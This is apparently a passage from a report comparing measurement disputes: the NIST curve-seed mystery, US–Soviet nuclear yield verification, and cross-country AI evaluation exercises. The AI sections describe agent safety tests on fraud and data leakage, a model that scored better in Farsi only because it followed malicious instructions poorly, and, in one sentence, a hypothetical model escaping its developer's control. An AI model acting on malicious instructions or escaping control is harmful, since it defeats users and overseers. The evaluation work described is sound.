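Dual_EC_DRBG made an innocent explanation of the curve seeds harder to accept. According to Cook, Bernstein wrote to Jerry Solinas of the NSA in 2014 to ask about them. Solinas, who died in 2023, said he had made them by scrambling a humorous English sentence, but he couldn't remember it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob Reiter, who had written the code, couldn't remember the details either. Weis asked NIST for its records in 2019 and was told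 it had none, according to *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

That October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for the answer. Amateur investigators had been looking for a sentence, and there wasn't one. On 15 October 2026 a team at Anthropic, which included Weis, claimed the prize. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with a program of his own. The NSA had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tried one seed after another until it found a valid curve. The clock readings and the position of each successful seed were:

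| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Seed used | Valid seeds passed over first |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

The last column is still unexplained. If some related curves from the same sessions are included, the method produces 21 valid seeds, only 10 of which were published. Valsorda suspects either a bug in the original program or an extra step that used up random numbers.

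The gap leaves room for some choice by the NSA, but very little. Valsorda assumes that the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 candidates after it. That gives

$$2 \times 365 \times 86{,}400 \times 16 \approx 1 \text{ billion} \approx 2^{30}$$

possible seeds. In 2017 Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange had described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it relied on having about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds to choose from, roughly a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the new finding completely rules out their method. It can't rule out a weakness in all curves of this kind, but the choice of seed wouldn't matter then anyway.

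### What the suspicion cost

Cook writes that doubts about the seeds held back use of the NIST curves. The doubts may have pushed some people towards Curve25519, a competing design by Bernstein, but the NIST curves still spread, and Valsorda noted when he announced the prize that they secured much of the web. He says practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery, and Anthropic also says most researchers already trusted the curves. One reason was an argument by Koblitz and Menezes that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that everyone else had missed for many years.

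The doubts lasted longest among people who couldn't follow that argument. Valsorda offered the prize partly because he thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography. He now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's, though signatures that resist quantum computers are due to replace both soon. If someone had written a note in 1998 with five clock readings and a few lines of code, it could have prevented most of the speculation.

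Explaining a choice doesn't always prove it was honest. A group of mostly German cryptographers published the Brainpool curves in 2005 and took their starting values from the digits of π and *e*, which nobody could have rigged. But Bernstein, Lange and several colleagues showed in 2014 that a designer can choose among many respectable constants and ways of processing them. They tried combinations until they got a curve whose published coefficient contained the string "BADA55", and every step of their explanation looked natural. A good record therefore has to limit the alternatives the designer could have tried.

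### Open breaks and hidden influence

The European suspension was a political break. EURAMET announced it, gave the reason and listed the comparisons affected. An Indian or Brazilian institute could see which work had stopped and had no new reason to doubt measurements from either side. If the sanctions end, the laboratories can resume exchanging standards and check whether their results have drifted apart.

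Nobody could draw up such a list when the influence was hidden. Once people believed that the NSA had tampered with one standard, they had reason to question every other standard it had helped to write, including curves published six years earlier. EURAMET's break with Russia followed the political divisions of the war, but some of the strongest objections to American ciphers at ISO came from US allies.

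The checks that metrology institutes use would not have caught the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. A key comparison can expose a laboratory whose kilogram is too heavy, because its result differs from the others'. But two laboratories that ran Dual_EC_DRBG from the same secret number would get the same output with or without a trapdoor, because the possible fault was in the specification they shared. Finding it took people who understood the design and asked why the designers had made each choice. Kelsey asked two years before publication, but NIST didn't insist on a proper answer.

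Political rivalry can contribute to both kinds of breakdown, which makes motives hard to separate. In February 2025, China invited proposals for its own quantum-resistant encryption standards, and some observers suspected it feared American backdoors. But China had been publishing national ciphers since at least 2006, seven years before the Snowden documents appeared, so it probably wanted independence from American standards anyway.

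## How did the United States and the Soviet Union settle a dispute over measuring nuclear tests?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had to measure the power of each other's nuclear bombs, which both would rather have hidden, unlike the objects that institutes measure in a key comparison. On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to a yield of 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT), roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they kept to the limit from the spring of 1976, but the US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990. In between, Americans argued about whether the Soviets were cheating.

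The limit had little to do with what seismologists could measure. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that his delegation had left the number to the leaders' meeting. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. The highest interfered least with American weapons, and both sides tested much larger bombs in the two years before it took effect.

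### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists convert a station's recording of them into a magnitude:

$$m = \log_{10}\left(\frac{A}{T}\right) + C$$

*A* is the size of the largest wave in the first few seconds, *T* is the length of one cycle, and *C* corrects for distance. If *T* stays the same, a wave ten times as large adds 1 to the magnitude. Magnitudes measured at different stations can differ by one unit or more for the same event, so seismologists average the values from many stations, as the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) explains.

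To convert magnitude to yield, analysts need explosions of known yield. The Americans had their own tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust, is hot under both sites, and hot rock weakens P waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, weakens them much less, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there than in Nevada.

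Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a relation for hard rock at each site, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

$$\text{Nevada: } m = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10}Y \qquad \text{Semipalatinsk: } m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y$$

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. The two relations give

$$10^{(6.1-3.92)/0.81} \approx 490 \text{ kilotons} \qquad 10^{(6.1-4.45)/0.75} \approx 160 \text{ kilotons}$$

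An analyst who used the Nevada formula would report a bomb more than three times the legal limit, while the right formula puts it close to the limit. Another pair of published formulas, reproduced by the National Research Council, gives about 390 and 140 kilotons. Seismologists could therefore reasonably disagree about whether this test was slightly over the limit, but not about whether to use the Nevada formula.

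The US government kept its constants secret, so these relations illustrate the problem but don't reproduce the official estimates. American officials had already seen this problem in a US test. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### Half a correction

*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that studies within the Defense Department had shown by the early 1970s that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction for geology. But when the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force unit that ran the monitoring network began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge.

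In 1977 the unit's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting. It recommended only about half the correction that the data supported. Evernden and Marsh put the official figure at 0.2 magnitude units, when the evidence pointed to at least 0.4. The Nevada relation above shows how much the difference matters for a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1:

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
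|---|---|
| None | 491 |
| 0.2 | 278 |
| 0.4 | 158 |

Evernden and Marsh complain that the government never explained its choice, but van der Vink and Paine say the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet bomb. That is sensible for military planners, who would rather overestimate a warhead than underestimate it, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether a country has broken a treaty, because it makes legal tests near the limit look illegal.

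The Air Force and the White House controlled the correction, and outsiders couldn't check the official calculation without the secret constants. Van der Vink and Paine see a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether the government could verify a test limit also opposed stricter limits. Paine wasn't neutral either, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American campaign group that wanted to end testing.

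The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* makes the opposite accusation, that the Carter administration introduced the correction to make tests of about 300 kilotons look legal. The correction was convenient for Carter, who was seeking a complete test ban. But eleven years before the limit took effect, the Alaskan test had shown that a correction was needed.

### The "likely" violations

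From 1981 the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The accusations had some basis, because the largest Soviet tests rose from a magnitude of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 a few years later. A test of magnitude 6.2 in Nevada would have a yield of 600 to 700 kilotons.

Seismologists could check those estimates with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and lose little strength in hot mantle rock. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that P waves and a Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as large as Rayleigh waves did. A correction of about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk made the two sets of yields agree, and P-wave travel times suggested the same correction. Five large tests still averaged about 175 kilotons, but Evernden and Marsh thought small errors in the method more likely explained this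 than cheating did.

Livermore, one of the laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, also found no evidence of cheating, and its director repeated this to Congress in 1985. His testimony is especially credible because a weapons laboratory had little to gain from defending the Soviet Union.

Officials also presented the uncertainty misleadingly. They told Congress that seismic estimates were accurate only to within a factor of 2, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or above. If the errors were independent, the chance of hiding three such tests would be at most about 1 in 64,000. However, an error in the site correction would push every estimate in the same direction, so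 averaging more tests couldn't remove it. Correcting it would require a measurement at the Soviet site.

In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency told Congress that the United States couldn't yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as his reason for saying that the Soviets were probably cheating. By that reasoning, any country whose tests were hard to measure would probably be cheating.

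### A cable beside the bomb

President Reagan wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. The shock starts out faster in a larger explosion, so its speed indicates the yield. Lamb, a physicist who studied such methods, notes that they are more intrusive than seismology.

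American officials expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for large explosions in familiar kinds of rock. The method relied partly on experience from earlier tests, although the officials called it a direct measurement. For a 62-kiloton American explosion in granite, one stretch of the recording gave an average of 110 kilotons and a shorter stretch gave 60, so an analyst had to know which stretch to use. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismology.

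CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, because the crew has to know where to drill. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw such limitations as virtues, because the longer the two countries spent on CORRTEX, the easier it would be to put off a complete test ban.

The Soviet government had meanwhile become much more open. It stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985, and its Academy of Sciences agreed in 1986 to let the NRDC install three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The next year members of Congress proposed 12 official American stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory.

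### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments agreed that each would explode a bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own site while the other measured it there. Both used shock-wave methods and seismic instruments. The American explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada in August, and the Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side also gave the other the yields of five earlier tests.

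The governments were still keeping the official results secret in late 1991, so most of the public figures come from press reports. These are the yields in kilotons:

| | Shock wave, measured at the site | Seismic waves |
|---|---|---|
| American explosion | 155 to 163 (American) | 140 (Soviet) |
| Soviet explosion | 115 (American), 122 (Soviet) | 113 (American academics) |

The last figure comes from *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989), which used calibration curves from before the experiment. The figure was within about 8% of both on-site results. This is good evidence that the academic seismologists had been using roughly the right correction.

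In Nevada, the method that American officials favoured measured their own bomb at 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while the method they had dismissed gave a yield under it. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and it was probably right. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, the true yield could have been anywhere from about 125 to 212 kilotons. But the Soviet Union had a similar defence against the American charges, and its news agency, TASS, ran a story about the American "violation".

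### The protocol of 1990

American analysts had now measured the yield of a Soviet explosion themselves. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reports that on-site measurements, better knowledge of the geology and new methods of analysis had all helped lower American estimates of past Soviet yields. In February 1990 the U.S. government stopped accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the treaty's limit.

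On 1 June George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the treaty. It allowed each country to inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. Above 50 kilotons, inspectors could also measure the shock wave and use seismic stations inside the host country. These low thresholds made cheating harder, because a state that wanted to hide a 300-kiloton test from inspectors now had to make it look like one of about 35 kilotons instead of 150. The committee thought the Soviets might manage this in a huge underground cavity, but that it would take several years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

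The protocol also had to protect secrets that the visitors didn't need to know. It let the host escort the measuring crews, inspect their equipment and require devices that limited what their instruments could pick up.

The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976 but couldn't rule out a few slight ones. Sykes (1991) reached a similar conclusion in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*. He estimated that five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons. All five were consistent with compliance, although he couldn't exclude an excess of 10% or less. The two countries had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, so even a real excess might not have been cheating.

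On 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the treaty. The committee thought the earlier uncertainty had justified negotiating stricter checks. Van der Vink and Paine regard most of the dispute as a way of delaying a complete ban. The uncertainty was real, but the American government had helped prolong it by using too small a correction and rejecting the seismic stations.

### Scientists who started before the treaty

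Other scientists were already preparing to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests, which governments hadn't agreed to. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect and identify seismic events together. The group later reported that in its first trial, in 1984, countries exchanged basic measurements over the network that weather services use. Console writes in *The GSE Story* that this first system relied mainly on summary data such as wave sizes.

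In 1987 the Group of Scientific Experts agreed to hold a second trial that would also include full recordings of the seismic waves, which let other countries redo the analysis. A later report by the group lists 32 countries whose experts had contributed research, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan. *GSETT 3* (1994) sets out plans for a third trial under realistic operating conditions. When the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, the experts had spent two decades finding out what worked without having to accuse any country of a violation.

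### Why the two sides could agree

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the size of explosions, but they agreed on what a kiloton was. Each could also determine the yield of its own bombs from their radioactive debris, so the country that ran a test could check any seismic estimate of it. AI testers have no unit like the kiloton for dangerous abilities, which is a serious obstacle to any agreement on tests between the United States and China.

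Even with a shared unit, measurements had to be calibrated at both sites. The negotiators had understood this in 1974, when they promised to exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area. But the exchange was due only after ratification. Carter didn't pursue ratification because he preferred a complete ban. Later, some senators held back because they didn't trust the yield estimates, which the exchange would have improved. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, more than two years before the Senate voted.

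Calibrating with one explosion at Semipalatinsk would still have left errors in yield estimates for other parts of the site. Sykes found that, for explosions of the same yield, P waves were 0.145 magnitude units weaker from the north-east of the site's Shagan River area than from the south-west. By his formula, an explosion in the north-east therefore had a yield about 50% larger than one of the same magnitude in the south-west.

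Sharing data let other people check the results. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many old tests. Sykes built a formula without using the Soviet figures for Shagan River, and its estimates closely matched them. Ringdal (1989) compared Soviet yields with recordings from Norway and found that another type of seismic wave could give very accurate yield estimates. Neither government could stop such checks entirely, because seismic waves cross borders. But the American government refused to release the Soviet data from the joint experiment, reportedly even after Soviet officials had agreed to publication. The NRDC and a group of lawyers sued for the data and lost.

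The accusations continued even after the evidence improved. The US government had begun to move towards the proper correction by 1987, but still alleged likely violations the following year. The two governments settled the dispute only as the Cold War was ending, when both wanted to. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that negotiators had accepted the American approach partly to avoid offending Reagan and Bush while seeking cuts in other weapons.

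Both sides also gave up little by agreeing to a 150-kiloton limit. They had tested their larger warheads before 1976, and more accurate missiles had reduced the need for very powerful ones. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, a month after the Senate vote, so the Americans had almost no chance to use the inspection rights they had spent years negotiating.

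## Can AI tests be compared between countries?

In 1988 American and Soviet teams could compare their measurements because they had agreed to measure the same explosions. Governments can compare AI tests in a similar way by testing the same model, and a group of them has been trying this since late 2024. Their scores for the same model have sometimes been within two points of each other and sometimes more than 20 points apart.

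The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the launch also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content. A week later, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether the cooperation would last, because the American institute's future was in doubt and Britain seemed to be backing away from making developers submit their models for testing.

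### Why the Network dropped "safety" from its name

The Network's members confirmed its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the Network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes it as a move towards rigorous, comparable testing and away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks.

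Britain and the United States had both renamed their institutes earlier that year, so domestic politics probably influenced the Network's new name too. People who hoped the Network would push for limits on dangerous models have reason to be disappointed. But countries that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to count a model's mistakes, and the new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

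In February 2026 NIST announced that CAISI, the American institute, would promote "gold-standard measurement science" in the Network and "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Those aims will conflict if the best method makes American models look worse.

### What the joint exercises found

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that anyone could download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their results on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

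The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the text and how much they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

They couldn't correct the results on SQuAD2.0 in the same way, because nobody had made a mistake. This reading comprehension test includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The British team gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. The Singaporeans added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving their instructions, and got 82.7.

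The British and American results came with uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.3, which combine to

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$$

The gap between the two scores was 9.4 points, almost 19 times as large. The stated uncertainties evidently left out the choice of instructions, which affected the scores far more than anything they included. Both scores are defensible, but the British one is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to what the model can do.

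*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) introduces the second exercise, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led. The testers gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, covering subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Both the models' safeguards and the AI judges that graded the answers worked better in some languages than in others. The United States isn't listed as a participant in this exercise or the next one.

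The third exercise, from July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute ran two models on 156 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The members shared the work of translating the tasks and judging what the agents did. An agent passed if, for example, it refused to find someone a fake passport. Model A passed 33 to 57% of the tasks and Model B 14 to 35%, depending on the language.

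Singapore ran all the main tests, so these figures can't show whether another institute would have got the same results. They do show how much the results depend on the grader. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. The humans also disagreed among themselves about what counts as harm, such as whether an agent should be allowed to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Canadian appendix gives Model A an English pass rate of 57.1%, while the French appendix gives 60%.

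Differences between languages can be misleading too. Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information, but the Canadian team thinks this was just because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. If so, the model will become less safe in Farsi as it gets better at the language.

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cyber part of the exercise, as European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms. They gave two other models 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, ten times each. After agreeing on a baseline, each institute changed some of the settings. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions made little difference. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, mattered more. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on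 one benchmark by about 39%. (The list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F, but the detailed results point to Model E.)

Some attempts failed because of faults in the test environment. On the easier benchmark, a keyword search found signs of these faults, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A better model might have worked around these problems, but a country that fixed them would still report higher scores than one that didn't.

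The main statistical analysis accounted for the model, the benchmark and the settings, but not for which institute ran the test, so it can't show whether the three institutes agreed.

### Two laboratories, the same scenarios

Singapore and South Korea ran a much better test of agreement in 2026, outside the Network-wide exercises. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes 12 office tasks in which an agent could accidentally leak private information. In one, the agent had to send a meeting summary to another company without mentioning that its own employer was thinking of suing that company. Each country's institute designed six of the tasks, and both ran all 12 on the same three models, ten times per model, with software they had built separately.

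These are the percentages of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing:

| | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scenarios, Model A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore's scenarios, Model B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore's scenarios, Model C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
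| South Korea's scenarios, Model C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Five of the six pairs are within 5 points of each other, and the two institutes ranked the models in the same order on each set of scenarios. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where it succeeded in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in South Korea. If the runs were independent, the gap in standard errors is

$$\frac{0.583 - 0.350}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.583 \times 0.417}{60} + \dfrac{0.350 \times 0.650}{60}}} \approx 2.6$$

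Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The two institutes agreed almost perfectly on leaks, since Model B leaked nothing in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's. They differed on how often it finished the job properly, which would matter to a company choosing an office assistant but not to a government that cared only about privacy.

Baek and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The simulated user talked to the agent directly in Singapore's version, while in South Korea's the agent had to call the user as if it were a tool. Singapore simulated some online services that South Korea connected to for real. The institutes also had different rules for cutting off overlong runs.

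Even the counting rules affected the results. Model A succeeded in 12 runs of the Korean scenarios in each country, and Singapore's percentage is higher only because it left out four runs that had hit the limit. Safety scores are also hard to compare, because an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. On the Korean scenarios, 19.1% of the safety checks didn't apply to Model C in South Korea's runs because it hadn't got far enough, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's.

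Rival governments would probably disagree more than these two institutes did, because the institutes shared their scenarios and marking criteria, and used the same AI model both to play the user and to grade the agents. If that model made a systematic error, both sets of results would have contained it, and people checked only a tenth of the runs.

### What the members have agreed

The Network completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. NAAIMES advises testers to define what they want to measure before they start, grade every model by the same rules, report the uncertainty and keep full records. It also advises them to check AI judges against human graders and state whether the model's safeguards were on.

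Under one rule, testers should adjust their instructions on one set of questions and report the result on another, to stop them from making adjustments until the score looks right. With 100 questions, a tester might try out ideas on 3, adjust the setup on 75 and keep the other 22 unseen until the end.

The guide is less strict about instructions, letting testers give every model the same prompt or tailor the prompt to each model, depending on what they want to find out. The British and American teams could therefore have followed the guide exactly on SQuAD2.0 and still reported scores more than nine points apart, though readers would at least have known why.

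The guide covers only tests that a computer runs and grades automatically. It excludes tests of safeguards, of agents and of how a model tends to behave, and it doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. It therefore wouldn't have settled the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards or shown how to interpret UK AISI's Zero Energy result. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will work on agents next.

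In February, they had already listed some disagreements, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*: whether a test should start from a theory of how harm would happen, what testers should keep secret, and what to prioritize when money is short. Individual members have since offered answers. France's institute suggests starting with the decision that a test will inform and trying something cheap first. Canada's institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, wants testers to publish enough for others to understand and trust their results, but would keep some material private, such as test questions about biological weapons.

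The Network's guide doesn't provide for the regular comparisons, outside reviews or mutual recognition that metrology institutes rely on. If Singapore's government had to decide whether to buy Model B, it could use its own institute's 58% or South Korea's 35%, and the guide wouldn't help it choose between them. Members can still cooperate more closely, as Britain and the United States did when they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

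### China's separate system

China attended the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in 2023, and signed its declaration, but it isn't in the Network. It is unclear whether the members ever invited China.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published detailed requirements for these assessments, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

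The 2024 requirements list 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that goes against "core socialist values". A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every political question.

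China therefore has a numerical pass mark, which the EU's AI Act lacks. But some answers that score well on the Chinese test would look like censorship to a British or American tester. Better testing methods wouldn't resolve that, because the two sides want models to do different things. They agree more about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which threaten both.

Several Chinese bodies test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. In February 2025 these and other organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations,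 so a foreign institute wanting to compare results would still need to work with one of the laboratories.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand came to the city's annual AI conference a year later, and argues that China is filling a gap left by American contempt for alliances. None of the three countries belongs to the Network. If they adopted Chinese tests, companies selling there would have to meet China's definition of a safe answer, and China would gain the kind of structural power Strange described.

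The divide between the US and China over AI is widening, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), but it hasn't ended all contact. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features an American participant in unofficial talks on AI and national security, which had been running for seven years, and mentions shared worries about cyber and biological risks. By November the two governments were moving forward with a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting emergencies, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

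An emergency channel is useful even if neither side accepts the other's tests. American officials could warn China that a model had escaped its developer's control without the two countries agreeing on how to measure the model's abilities. Joint testing would be a bigger step. The two countries could start with a downloadable model, as the Network did with Llama, so that neither would have to reveal secrets.

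### Proposals for a wider system

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends tests that vary little from one region to another, even if one country makes them compulsory and another leaves them voluntary. A company could then test its model once and use the result in many markets, which would help small companies most. The paper appeared on a website run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, with a disclaimer that the views aren't necessarily the OECD's.

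The roadmap also recommends adapting tests to local languages, cultures and norms. That is sensible, but each adaptation makes results harder to compare. When Singapore's team translated Kenyan fraud tasks into Hindi for the third exercise, it replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money. This made the task more realistic for an Indian user, but a change in the score could have come from either the language or the payment service. The roadmap calls for input from governments, companies, academics and campaigners, but doesn't explain who would decide if they disagreed.

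On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". A company could therefore refuse outside testing it considered inappropriate without breaking its promise. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two countries whose results most need comparing, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

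Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN includes China and nearly every country that the Network leaves out. But a year is very short for agreeing on measurements. The seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades preparing to monitor a nuclear test ban, even though they already had a unit for the size of an explosion, the kiloton. Governments could more realistically use the year to agree on which dangers to measure and who would run the first comparisons.

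### One system or several?

If the whole world used a single AI test, a company that influenced the choice of questions would improve its results everywhere at once, and developers would have a strong reason to train their models for that one exam. With separate tests, the company would have to influence several institutes that answer to different governments.

Separate tests can also catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each of three institutes has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

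$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or less than 1%. But if all three rely on the same AI judge and its blind spot causes the errors, the chance stays close to 20%. Having several institutes therefore helps only if they really work differently. It also produces more false alarms. If each institute wrongly fails a safe model 10% of the time, about 27% of safe models will fail at least one test.

The case against separate tests is that each state could certify its own companies. A government that wants its AI industry to succeed has a motive to test domestic models leniently and foreign ones strictly. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 showed how much the choice of benchmarks can change the apparent gap between two countries' models, so an unscrupulous institute could choose benchmarks that give the result it wants.

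Countries could partly solve this problem by testing each other's models, but access is uneven. American institutes can download many of the best Chinese models and remove their safeguards, while the developers of the best American models keep the files private. China would therefore have to accept American test results for those models or have none. Under a purely national system, the most capable models would get the least foreign scrutiny.

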